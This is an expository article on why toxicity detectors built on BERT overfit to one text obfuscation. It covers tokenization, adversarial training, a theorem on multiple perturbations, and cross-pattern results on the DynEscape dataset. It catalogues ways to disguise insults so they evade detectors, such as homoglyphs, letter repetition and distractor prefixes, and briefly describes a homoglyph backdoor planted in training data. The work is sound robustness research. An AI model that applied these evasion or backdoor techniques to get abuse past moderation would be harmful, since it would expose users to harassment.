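# Overfitting of content-moderation detectors to one obfuscation type, and the cost of hand-built attack datasets

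## What it means for a detector to overfit to one obfuscation

Content moderation means finding text that breaks a platform's rules, such as insults, threats and hate speech, and deciding what to do with it. Large platforms receive far more text than people can read, so they use a detector, a program that labels each text as harmful or harmless. People can disguise harmful text to get it past the detector, for example by misspelling a telltale word or replacing a letter with a symbol of the same shape. An edit that changes a text's form but leaves its meaning clear to human readers is a perturbation, and a perturbation made to get past a detector is an obfuscation.

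A detector trained on disguised text will usually learn to recognise the disguise, and it may learn little else. A detector with this fault, called pattern overfitting, performs well on new examples of the disguise in its training data but poorly on other disguises. How much this matters depends on how far training on one attack carries over to others and, where it does not carry over, how much it costs to collect data for each attack.

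### From a text to a verdict

Most moderation detectors start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned patterns of language from a large body of text. Google's BERT is a common choice. A tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A familiar word may be a single token, but an odd spelling of it breaks up into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers then revise each vector using the others. BERT also places a special marker at the start of the text, and developers use the vector at that position, h, as a summary of the whole text.

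A small classifier turns the summary into a score. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, put a single linear layer on top of BERT for this purpose. In a detector of this type the score is

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training determines the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The detector labels the text harmful if s reaches a threshold t.

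Training does not settle t. Somebody has to choose it. The detector in *FlexGuard* (2026) gives scores from 0 to 100, with suggested cut-offs of 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one; a developer with a small set of labelled texts can instead try every threshold and keep the best. Perspective API, the best-known public scoring service, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A user on GitHub, the code-sharing site, quotes its documentation: "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, which means that eight readers in ten would find the comment toxic. The reply there suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for scores of this kind, to be moved according to which error the user can better tolerate. (Perspective itself has little time left. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.)

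Some detectors don't use subword tokens. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads the raw bytes of a text, partly because a fixed vocabulary works poorly for misspellings and emojis. Jigsaw deployed the model for ten languages in December 2021.

### Ways of disguising "idiot"

In an early attack, described in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (February 2017) altered the abusive words in sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration site. A comment ending in "you're an idiot" had a toxicity score of 84%, which fell to 20% when the word was spelled "idiiot". The researchers could see only the scores and had no access to the model or its training data.

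Lowering the threshold seems unlikely to fix this. Hosseini and colleagues found that most random and misspelled words scored 34%, and the same comment with "you're not an idiot" scored 73%. Any threshold low enough to catch "idiiot" would also have flagged gibberish and the denial of the insult.

A perturbation pattern is a rule for altering text, such as repeating a letter. *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts nine of these patterns into character, word and sentence levels. Character-level patterns change the spelling of a word such as "idiot". The writer inserts symbols, drops a letter, repeats letters ("iddddioot"), swaps two letters ("idoit"), or uses a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code ("idi0t", with a zero). At word level, the writer replaces a letter with an asterisk ("i*iot")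 or a whole word or phrase with slang or an abbreviation. Sentence-level patterns leave "idiot" unchanged and add text around it, such as a run of unrelated harmless words or an opening claim to be a scientist.

Obfuscation patterns that work by the same mechanism form a perturbation family. Repeating letters and swapping them belong to the same family because both rearrange ordinary Latin letters. Replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" belongs to a different family, since it changes only the character code and leaves the word looking the same.

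Some levels of obfuscation do more damage than others. Kurita and colleagues attacked a BERT detector with character edits and, separately, with distractors, which are harmless words copied from the comment and appended to it. On Wikipedia comments, the character edits cut the detector's recall (the share of harmful texts it flags) by a third, and the distractors cut it by less than 4%. On tweets, the character edits cut recall by 57% and the distractors by 10%. The researchers' explanation is that character edits remove the evidence the detector relies on, whereas distractors only dilute it.

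Obfuscation only works as an attack if people can still understand the text, so these experiments also need evidence from human readers. For the combined attack, Kurita and colleagues had ten participants rate 200 comments, in the original or the perturbed form, and found no statistically significant difference in perceived toxicity at the 1% level. This test is lenient on the attack because a small panel and a strict significance level make a real difference easy to miss. Kang and colleagues asked three master's students how well the meaning had survived and got an average of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The design of *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test set of Chinese texts with altered characters, reflects the same concern, since a detector's failure is weaker evidence about its robustness when the visible text no longer supports the intended reading.

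### Training on the disguise

When a new disguise appears, a moderation team can write a rule against it or retrain the detector, and many do both. Roblox (2026), the games platform, describes an original text filter that combined a rules-based system, which could block new violations within minutes of a real-world event, with specialised models trained on simulated and real samples. A rule for "idiiot" is quick to write, but it doesn't catch "idiooot".

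Retraining usually means fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to make the total error on a dataset D as small as possible:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ L(F(x; θ), y), summed over the pairs (x, y) in D.

Here x is a text, y its correct label, F the detector and L a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to D with their correct labels, so "you're an idiiot" is labeled harmful, just like "you're an idiot".

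Training on a disguise with a known rule is attractive because a program can apply the rule to comments that people have already labelled, and the labels carry over. Kang and colleagues built a dataset of 38,000 perturbed texts this way without any new annotation. Such training also works against the disguise it uses. Lees and colleagues listed readable substitutes for every letter of the alphabet and had a program replace letters at random from the list. Their byte-level detector lost accuracy on the altered text, but recovered all of it after fine-tuning on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. A rival model with subword tokens, mT5-small, recovered to within 2.1 points of its score on plain text.

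Those are good results, but the detectors were trained on substitutes from the same list used to attack them. Kurita and colleagues say adversarial training in general is limited in this way, because the defender needs to know the details of the attack in advance. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word.

### Two kinds of overfitting

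Ordinary overfitting happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new examples of the same kind. The standard check is a test split, which is part of the data that the developer sets aside before training and uses to measure the finished model. If the model has memorised its training comments, it will score lower on the unseen ones.

A held-out test split does not reveal overfitting to one obfuscation pattern if the test comments use the same pattern as the training comments. Suppose a developer repeats letters in every comment of a dataset and then splits it. The test comments are new, but they also have repeated letters, so anything the detector has learned about repeated letters helps it as much there as in training. A larger test split made by the same rule would give a more precise score, but it still would not measure how well the detector handles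 swapped letters or homoglyphs.

If the developer disguises only the harmful texts, "repeated letters mean harm" is a perfect rule, and a detector can follow it without recognising a single insult. Kang and colleagues blocked this shortcut by perturbing the harmless texts in the same way as the harmful ones. Even so, a BERT detector trained on repeated letters got 84% of new repeated-letter texts right but only about 50%, no better than guessing, on each of the eight other patterns. *ContiGuard*, a later paper by Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), attributes this failure partly to features that come from the manipulation itself, such as which letters of "idiot" someone has repeated and how often. These features take up the detector's capacity and have little to do with toxicity.

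Let A(p, q) be the accuracy of a detector trained on pattern p and tested on new texts with pattern q. Ordinary overfitting is a gap between accuracy on the training texts and A(p, p). Pattern overfitting is a gap between A(p, p) and A(p, q), so measuring it requires testing on a different pattern. A cross-pattern test does this for every pair by training on one pattern and testing on each of the others. When the training data mixes several attacks, the equivalent is a held-out attack, a type that the developer uses only for testing.

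Even then, a low A(p, q) can have more than one explanation. Pattern q may be so destructive that no detector could handle it, and A(q, q), the accuracy on q of a detector trained on q, helps check this. A(p, q) should also be compared with the detector's accuracy on q before any training on perturbed text. If that accuracy was 60% and is still 60% after training on p, the training did not help with q. If it falls to 50%, the training made the detector worse on q.

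### Four measures and an invented example

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. On balanced data, with as many harmful as harmless texts, a detector that guesses at random gets about 50%, and one that gives every text the same label gets exactly 50%. But only 9.5% of the Wikipedia comments that Kurita and colleagues used were toxic, so a detector that labeled them all harmless would be right 90.5% of the time.

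Attack success rate is the share of attacked harmful texts that the detector labels harmless. False positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed text, which matters because most users do not disguise anything. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. When Kurita and colleagues trained BERT on attacked comments, its F1 score on plain Wikipedia comments, a combined measure of missed insults and false alarms, fell by 4.6%. This loss may not be inevitable. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), models trained only on obfuscated text also did well on plain toxic text.

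Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, are both fine-tuned on text disguised with repeated letters. Each test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, all disguised the same way.

| Test set | Detector | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | A and B | 90 | 10 | 90% (clean accuracy) | does not apply | 10% |
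| Repeated letters | A and B | 88 | 12 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Homoglyphs | A | 4 | 2 | 51% | 96% | 2% |
| Homoglyphs | B | 97 | 95 | 51% | 3% | 95% |

A developer who looked only at plain text and repeated letters would confidently release either detector. Homoglyphs reduce the accuracy of both to 51%, but the detectors fail in opposite ways. Detector A lets almost everything through, while Detector B has an attack success rate of only 3% because it flags almost everything, including 95 of the 100 harmless texts. Ranking them by attack success alone would put B far above A, and ranking them by false positives alone would reverse the order.

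Real detectors can be this lopsided even on text that isn't obfuscated. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports results for a model called Laya on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with hate-speech labels. In one configuration, 72.3% of the posts Laya flagged deserved the flag, but it flagged only 6.1% of the posts it should have.

Attack success rate can also mislead, because it counts harmful texts that the detector would have missed without the disguise. In the invented example, 12 harmful texts with repeated letters get through, but both detectors already miss 10 harmful texts in plain form, so the disguise may account for as few as two of the 12. *SinoGlyphBench* therefore pairs each disguised text with its original and reports conditioned accuracy, which is the share of texts judged correctly in plain form that the detector still judges correctly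 once they are disguised.

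## Why robustness to one perturbation need not carry over to another

A person who can read "idiiot" can usually read "idoit" too, because they recognize the same word in both. But a detector receives tokens, and the tokenizer may split the two spellings into sequences that have little in common.

### What the tokenizer does to "idiot"

BERT's tokenizer splits text at the spaces and looks up each word in a fixed list. If a word isn't in the list, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest until it reaches the end. A single wrong letter can therefore break a word into several tokens. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022), "boston"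 is a single token and "bosfon" is three.

How "idiot" splits depends on the list's entries. The table uses a small invented list containing the whole word "idiot", the pieces "id" and "-ot", and each individual Latin letter. A hyphen marks a piece that continues a word.

| Form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain, "idiot" | idiot |
| Repeated letter, "idiiot" | id, -i, -i, -ot |
| Swapped letters, "idoit" | id, -o, -i, -t |
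| Spaces, "i d i o t" | i, d, i, o, t |
| Cyrillic "о", if the list has that letter | id, -i, -о (Cyrillic), -t |
| Cyrillic "о", if the list lacks it | one token that stands for any unknown text |

No disguised form contains the token "idiot", so what the model has learned about that token no longer applies directly. The detector has to rely on pieces that also appear in harmless words. On this list, "idiom" is split into "id", "-i", "-o" and "-m", so its tokens look more like those of the swapped insult than the plain insult's do.

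The last row is the worst case because the model receives nothing of the word. This happens with the real BERT tokenizer. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes a test in which look-alikes replaced the first three characters of a word and the tokenizer returned only the unknown-text token. *Noisy Text Data* also tested BERT on misspelled words left whole, so that each became unknown text, and the model did worse than when the words were broken into pieces.

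The damage from a misspelling depends on which word it changes. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), BERT classified sentences as positive or negative in tone with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in the word that most influenced its prediction cut this to 69.0%, while one typo in the least influential word left it at 91.7%. People who disguise an insult naturally alter the important word.

### Which vectors fine-tuning changes

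Each entry on the tokenizer's list has its own vector, a row in a large table W, and a detector begins by looking up the row for every token in the text. During fine-tuning, the gradient for the row of token v is

∂L/∂W_v = Σ δ_t, summed over the positions t where token v occurs.

The gradient of the error L with respect to the vector for token v is the sum of δ_t over the positions t where v occurs, where δ_t measures how L would respond to a change in the vector at position t. If v never occurs in the training texts, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the pretraining of language models, and *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes the same sparse gradient in post-training. Fine-tuning on "idiiot" and "idoit" therefore adjusts the vectors for "id", "-i" and "-o" but leaves the vector for a Cyrillic "о" unchanged from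 pretraining.

Weight decay, which many training recipes include, is a small exception because it shrinks every vector slightly at each step, whether or not its token occurs. In the chemistry model of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), it drove the vectors of unseen tokens towards zero during pretraining. It has little effect in a short fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay rate of 0.01, weight decay leaves a vector with 99.94% of its length after 3,000 steps. Fine-tuning the chemistry model on metal compounds changed mainly the vectors of tokens that were missing from the pretraining data, which gives some direct support for the account.

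An untouched vector may still be useful. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), 97.6% of the tokens on a list of 32,000 received more than 100 updates in a modest training run of 100 million tokens. A Cyrillic letter on a list of similar size has probably had some training too, though presumably from Russian names and quotations and hardly ever from inside English insults. Rare tokens get much less training than common ones. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that the rarest tokens would receive about 1,660 updates in a run of 200 billion tokens, or about 12 million steps at their settings.

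A model may be unable to distinguish between tokens that never occur in its training data. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) held 100 tokens out of training and found that their vectors became nearly identical. This is only an analogy for a BERT detector. The models in the paper use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, and the proof that the vectors collapse concerns prediction, whereas a detector in fine-tuning predicts only a label.

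### How much of this is measured

Researchers have observed tokenizers splitting misspelled words and have measured the loss of accuracy. Tokens absent from the training data receive no gradient because of how gradients are calculated. The claim that these missing updates make a detector overfit to one obfuscation pattern is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt that it is the full explanation.

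The vectors are only the detector's first layer. Every token then passes through the same later layers, and fine-tuning changes those for all texts. So training on Latin letters can change how the detector treats a Cyrillic letter without changing that letter's vector. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a BERT spam filter got much better at handling homoglyphs without seeing any in training, though it still did worse than one that had seen them.

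The token account also overestimates carry-over within the Latin alphabet. The detector that Kang and colleagues trained on repeated letters did no better than guessing on swapped ones. The account predicts that this training should have helped, because repeated and swapped letters produce some of the same tokens.

Homoglyph attacks on another kind of detector only partly fit this account. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which a developer had trained to recognise machine-written text. With 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts evaded the detector. With 20% replaced, 41% did. The paper suggests that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are more likely, since RoBERTa's tokenizer works from bytes and can represent any character. This explains the rise,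 but evasion stayed at 41% with 30% of the characters replaced. If unfamiliar tokens alone caused the evasion, adding more of them should have increased it further.

A more direct test would be to freeze every input vector, train on repeated letters, and compare the gap on homoglyphs with the gap after ordinary fine-tuning. If the gap stayed the same, the missing updates could not have caused it.

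### "Perturbed means harmful"

Pattern overfitting may also arise when a developer perturbs only the harmful training texts, because a detector can then learn to treat the perturbation itself as a sign of harm.

Models learn this kind of association easily enough for attackers to exploit it. In the *Hidden Backdoors* attack, an attacker plants training examples that pair look-alike characters with a chosen label, and the trained model gives that label whenever the characters appear. The unknown-text token helps the attack because a model can easily tell it from ordinary words. A developer who perturbs only harmful texts accidentally sets up the same association.

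A detector that relies on the shortcut can wrongly flag comments with innocent misspellings. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 500 are harmful, half of the harmful ones are disguised, and 10% of the harmless ones contain a typo that looks like the same perturbation. A detector that relied entirely on the shortcut would flag 250 harmful comments and 950 harmless ones, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong, even though the same rule was right every time in the training set.

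A detector may learn to treat the obfuscation itself as a sign of harmful content. This shortcut would presumably flag fewer harmless posts with homoglyphs than with typos, because people often make typos but rarely mix Latin and Cyrillic letters in one word by mistake.

Salman and colleagues' adversarial training shows how this kind of problem might look in practice. They perturbed spam but not legitimate messages. After training on the full set of attacks, BERT's false positive rate on ordinary legitimate messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of the 5,000 in the test. If only 5% of incoming messages are spam, their formula for precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) gives 94.6% before the training and 86.4% after it, so false alarms rise from about one in 18 flagged messages to one in seven. This result does not isolate the shortcut, because these legitimate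 messages had no added perturbations and adversarial training may raise false alarms for other reasons. The shortcut would show most clearly on legitimate messages with the same misspellings as the spam.

Perturbing both classes at the same rate removes the shortcut, because harmful texts are then as common among the perturbed texts as in the whole set. But the shortcut can't be the only cause of pattern overfitting, since Kang and colleagues' detectors overfitted despite this precaution.

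### When two kinds of robustness conflict

A better tokenizer and balanced training data might solve both of these problems, but a deeper one could remain if the features that survive one attack are the ones another attack destroys. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes robust training as restricting a classifier to features that are predictive both on the original data and after the permitted perturbation. Which features meet that requirement depends on the perturbation, so a classifier may have none that remain predictive under two different attacks.

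Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can happen. For a classifier f and a set S of permitted changes to an input, they define the adversarial risk as

R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1(f(x + r) ≠ y) ].

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one, and E is the average over inputs x with their correct labels y. An input counts as an error if even one permitted change leads to a wrong label. With several sets of changes, S_1 to S_n, there are two natural ways to combine the risks:

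R_avg = (1/n) Σ R(f; S_i)

R_max = R(f; S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_n).

R_avg is the mean error over the attack types. R_max is the error when the attacker can choose the most damaging type for each input, so it is never lower than R_avg. If one attack succeeds on 30% of inputs and another on a different 20%, R_avg is 25% and R_max is 50%. R_max is more realistic for moderation because users can switch between types of obfuscation.

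Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if R_avg, the adversarial error rate averaged over the two types, is at least 1/C for every classifier, where C is the number of labels. With two labels the bound is one half, which a classifier can match by always giving the same answer.

Their example has two labels, and the data arise as follows:

- y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
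- x_0 equals y with probability p_0, and −y otherwise.
- x_1, …, x_d are independent, each from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d.

The feature x_0 is a strong clue by itself. Each of the others is weak, but their sum is informative. One attack, an ℓ∞ perturbation, may change every feature by up to 2η, which is small when d is large. The other, an ℓ1 perturbation, may make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 2, and can put the whole amount into x_0. By Theorem 1, these attacks are mutually exclusive, meaning that R_avg ≥ 1/2 for every classifier f.

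In the proof, the small-change attack shifts the mean of each weak feature from yη to −yη, so that together they point to the wrong label, while x_0 still points to the right one. The large-change attack reverses x_0 and leaves the weak features as they were. An input with label +1 after the small changes therefore has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the large change, since in both x_0 points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Any answer the classifier gives to such an input is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks must then add up to 1, so its average error is one half. An attacker who can choose freely among the permitted changes will cause at least as much error.

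For example, let d = 100, α = 2 and p_0 = 0.95. Then η = 0.2, and the small-change attack can move each feature by 0.4.

A classifier that uses only x_0 misclassifies 5% of unattacked inputs. Changing x_0 by 0.4 can't turn +1 into a negative number, so the small-change attack leaves the error at 5%. Changing x_0 by 2 turns +1 into −1, which raises the error to 100%.

Another classifier adds up the 100 weak features and takes the sign of the sum. For an input with label +1, the sum has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, so it is negative, and the classifier wrong, 2.3% of the time. The small-change attack subtracts 0.4 from each feature, which lowers the mean to −20 and raises the error rate to 97.7%. The large-change attack can subtract only 2 in total, which lowers the mean to 18 and raises the error rate to 3.6%.

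| Classifier | No attack | Small change everywhere | One large change | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only x_0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 52.5% |
| Sums the other features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 3.6% | 50.7% |
| Always answers +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The proof uses two fixed changes, but an attacker can fit the change to the classifier, so both useful classifiers average slightly above one half. A developer who trained against only one of the attacks could reasonably be pleased with the result, even though the other attack would defeat the classifier almost completely.

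A further theorem covers attacks that slightly rotate or shift an image. In the model, such an attack moves x_0 to one of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. Any classifier's average risk across this attack and the small-change attack is then at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so robustness to one nearly rules out robustness to the other.

### Joint training on images

The results on real images were not as bad as the theorem's. Tramèr and Boneh used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They first trained a separate model against each attack, then trained joint models on either all the attacked versions of each image or only the most damaging one.

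Even with no trade-off, a joint model could at best match the weakest of the separate models when the attacker chooses the attack. The table compares that ideal with the models trained on the most damaging version.

| Images | Attacks | Joint model, attacker's choice | Ideal | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 66.2% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 71.0% | 5.3 |
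| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 91.4% | 7.6 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 52.4% | 71.8% | 19.4 |

An ℓ2 perturbation limits the sum of the squared changes. Joint robustness thus usually added 5 to 10 points of error. The last row is much worse, partly because of a training fault. Developers generate attacked images by following the model's gradients, and the joint model learned to make those gradients uninformative for ℓ1 and ℓ2. It looked robust to the attacks used in training, but other methods still found changes that worked.

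In some cases, training on one attack also helped with another. An ordinary CIFAR10 model had 0% accuracy under either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 attack. Training against ℓ1 alone raised accuracy under ℓ∞ to 53.4%, while training against ℓ∞ alone raised accuracy under ℓ1 to only 16.4%. Robustness can therefore carry over much more in one direction than in the other, so testing only one direction can be misleading.

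The joint CIFAR10 models classified all their attacked training images correctly and made errors only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised more because they had found too few features that withstood both attacks. Joint training also takes a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

A model that withstands each attack separately may still fail when someone combines them. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh proved that blending an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ1 attack, each at reduced strength, gains the attacker nothing over choosing the better one. Blending small pixel changes with a rotation or shift does help the attacker, cutting the jointly trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 blend had a smaller effect, lowering CIFAR10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A writer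 can likewise repeat one letter of "idiot" and replace another with a homoglyph, but whether that combination is stronger than either edit alone would need to be tested on text.

### What the theorem means for text

The theorem concerns a toy distribution, so it does not show that robustness to any one text obfuscation rules out robustness to another, and there is good reason to think that it usually does not. The proof requires a positive example under one attack to be indistinguishable from a negative example under the other. In moderation, that would mean an insult with repeated letters that looked exactly like a harmless comment with homoglyphs. But an obfuscation, by definition, leaves the meaning clear to human readers. If people can read both disguises, then there is a way to classify them correctly, and the difficulty is getting a detector to learn it. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions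 as simple as theirs are not necessarily evidence that such attacks are unavoidable in practice.

They also note that rotating or shifting a CIFAR10 image leaves black pixels at the edge. A program could detect those pixels and send the image to whichever separate model suits it, which would achieve the ideal average accuracy. Their jointly trained model did not learn to do this. A trained model's shortfall may therefore reflect a limit of the training method, even where the data allow something better. A similar approach is possible for homoglyphs, because a program can read a character's code directly.

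Later theory is more general but harder to apply. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews theoretical results that no model can both withstand every permitted perturbation and keep high accuracy. It also notes that a model robust to token substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrases or character edits, and that defending against one class of attack sometimes increases vulnerability to others. These claims all depend on which edits are permitted and how many an attacker may make. An impossibility result for every edit within some distance therefore provides little information about nine particular ways of disguising a word while keeping it readable to people. Joint training on the text itself, which Kang and colleagues carried out on all nine of their patterns, is more informative for those cases.

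## Experiments that train on one perturbation and test on the rest

Training a detector on one type of disguise and testing it on the others requires a dataset sorted by type, with enough examples of each to train on. Earlier datasets of disguised abuse covered at most a few types, and those that covered more than one mixed them together. Kang and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, DynEscape, and fine-tuned a separate detector on each of its nine types.

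### The DynEscape dataset

Kang and colleagues drew 20,000 toxic and 20,000 harmless comments from a set of 223,000 online comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. They took equal numbers because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones in the full set by almost ten to one.

A program then picked out the words worth disguising. It used public lists of swear words, words that Perspective API rated as toxic on their own, and words that tended to raise the API's score for a whole comment. To find the words that raised the score, it calculated

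E(w) = (1/|T_w|) Σ [s(t) − s(t without w)], summed over the comments t in T_w,

where T_w is the set of comments that contain the word w and s is the toxicity score. Any word with a positive average qualified. The program also took words that merely turned up in toxic comments much more often than chance would predict, whether or not they were offensive.

After perturbing a comment, the program ran a detector on it. If the detector still labeled the comment correctly, the program perturbed it again, up to a set number of attempts. The program kept only comments that the detector ended up mislabeling. The published algorithm makes no exception for harmless comments, so the harmless half of the dataset should consist of comments that the detector labeled toxic after the program perturbed them.

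This left 4,308 texts for each pattern, half of them toxic. Kang and colleagues used 2,584 for training, 1,294 for testing, and 430 for validation (checking progress during training). They fine-tuned nine copies of BERT, one per pattern, for up to 35 passes through the training texts. They trained a tenth copy, the joint detector, on all nine patterns together.

### Nine detectors on nine test sets

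Each column of the table is a detector, named after the pattern it was trained on, and each row is a test set. The figures are accuracy in per cent, with results on the trained pattern in bold. "Expert" is the opening claim to authority, and "Distractor" is the run of unrelated harmless words.

| Tested on | Insert | Repeat | Swap | Remove | Homoglyph | Mask | Slang | Expert | Distractor | All nine |
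|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | **81.22** | 50.00 | 52.01 | 79.52 | 53.71 | 73.72 | 58.27 | 50.77 | 50.77 | 85.39 |
| Repeat | 74.11 | **83.93** | 51.08 | 60.20 | 68.47 | 76.28 | 73.11 | 53.86 | 58.35 | 84.39 |
| Swap | 60.51 | 50.54 | **85.78** | 80.76 | 63.91 | 73.42 | 79.68 | 64.91 | 56.26 | 86.17 |
| Remove | 61.67 | 50.46 | 79.98 | **84.85** | 67.47 | 70.79 | 77.20 | 70.32 | 62.06 | 86.63 |
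| Homoglyph | 72.26 | 50.00 | 52.86 | 72.02 | **80.99** | 73.96 | 68.55 | 55.10 | 51.08 | 81.76 |
| Mask | 77.90 | 50.00 | 62.67 | 79.75 | 57.42 | **84.08** | 72.64 | 55.18 | 52.94 | 85.09 |
| Slang | 69.01 | 50.77 | 73.42 | 72.02 | 60.66 | 70.79 | **80.45** | 53.79 | 54.87 | 84.08 |
| Expert | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.08 | 50.23 | 51.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | **92.66** | 91.89 | 92.50 |
| Distractor | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.08 | 50.08 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 51.31 | 89.72 | **90.80** | 91.11 |

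The nine specialised detectors average 85% on the pattern they trained on and 62% on the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that such detectors "cannot generalize to unseen perturbations". That describes the detector trained on repeated letters well, but it seems too strong for the table as a whole, where 31 of the 72 cross-pattern scores are below 55% and 23 are above 70%.

Many of the scores near 50% probably don't come from random guessing. Eleven of the 72 scores are exactly 50.00%, but a detector that guessed at random would get exactly half of the 1,294 texts right only about one time in 45. In those eleven cases, the detector almost certainly gave every text the same label, though we can't tell which one from accuracy alone.

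### Which patterns help with which

The sharpest division in the table is between patterns that alter words and patterns that add a prefix to the text. The two prefixes transfer well to each other, at 90% and 92%. Detectors trained on altered words average 50% on the prefixes, and detectors trained on prefixes average 56% on altered words. A plausible explanation is that a prefix leaves words such as "idiot" correctly spelled, so the detector only has to ignore the opening.

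Among the seven patterns that alter words, the average cross-pattern score is 66%. The detector trained on removal scores well on swapping, and vice versa (80.76% and 79.98%). The detector trained on removed letters also scores 79.52% on inserted symbols, less than two points below the detector trained on them.

Between other pairs of perturbations, transfer works in only one direction. Training on inserted symbols gives 74.11% on repeated letters, but training on repeated letters gives 50.00% on inserted symbols. Likewise, training on masked letters gives 76.28% on repeated letters, and the reverse gives 50.00%. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that removing or masking a letter forces the detector to learn from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence, which is useful against many disguises. Repetition leaves all the letters in place, so a detector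 may be able to rely on the look of stretched words.

Homoglyphs are less of an exception than one might expect, given that they change character codes. Detectors trained on insertion, removal and masking, which leave the remaining letters in ordinary Latin script, score 72% to 74% on them. These scores may depend on which homoglyphs were used. The published example, "idi0t", uses a zero, which is common in BERT's training data, unlike a Cyrillic letter in an English word.

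Kang and colleagues give the example of a comment that disguises "you are dumb" by inserting symbols into the words. The detectors trained on repetition, swapping, homoglyphs and the two prefixes all missed it. These are the five detectors that score below 55% on inserted symbols in general.

Kang and colleagues also tested five of the detectors on texts with two disguises at once. Four of these combinations included the pattern a given detector was trained on, and in 19 of the 20 cases the detector did worse than on that pattern alone. On texts with both repeated letters and homoglyphs, the repetition detector fell from 83.93% to 70.09% and the homoglyph detector from 80.99% to 73.03%. A writer can therefore gain somewhat by adding a second disguise to one that the detector was trained on. Some of the results are hard to explain, however. For example, the homoglyph detector scored 81.45%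 on texts that combined removal with repetition, but only 67% and 68% on the two separately.

### Missing examples or conflicting demands

A detector might fail on swapped letters because it has never seen any, or because the features that would help with them make repeated letters harder to recognise. More varied training data would fix the first problem, but no amount of data would fix the second.

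The joint detector's results suggest that the specialised detectors do poorly on other patterns because they weren't trained on examples of them. The joint detector beats the specialised detectors on eight of the nine patterns and is 0.16 points behind on the ninth, the expert claim. If two of the patterns had been mutually exclusive in Tramèr and Boneh's sense, no detector could have averaged more than 50% across them, yet the joint detector's lowest score on any pattern is 81.76%. The comparison is loose because the theorem assumes an attacker who fits each change to the detector under attack, whereas DynEscape's disguises were fixed before the joint detector existed. A milder trade-off could still appear under a tailored attack.

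Joint training has a small advantage, averaging 86.35% against 84.97%. With test sets of this size, only the gains on inserted symbols (4.2 points) and slang (3.6 points) are clearly larger than chance would produce. *ContiGuard*, a second paper by Kang and colleagues, reports four scores for joint training, one for each order in which the patterns might arrive. The order should make no difference to a detector that trains on everything at once, so the range of scores, from 85.51% to 86.31%, gives an idea of the variation between runs.

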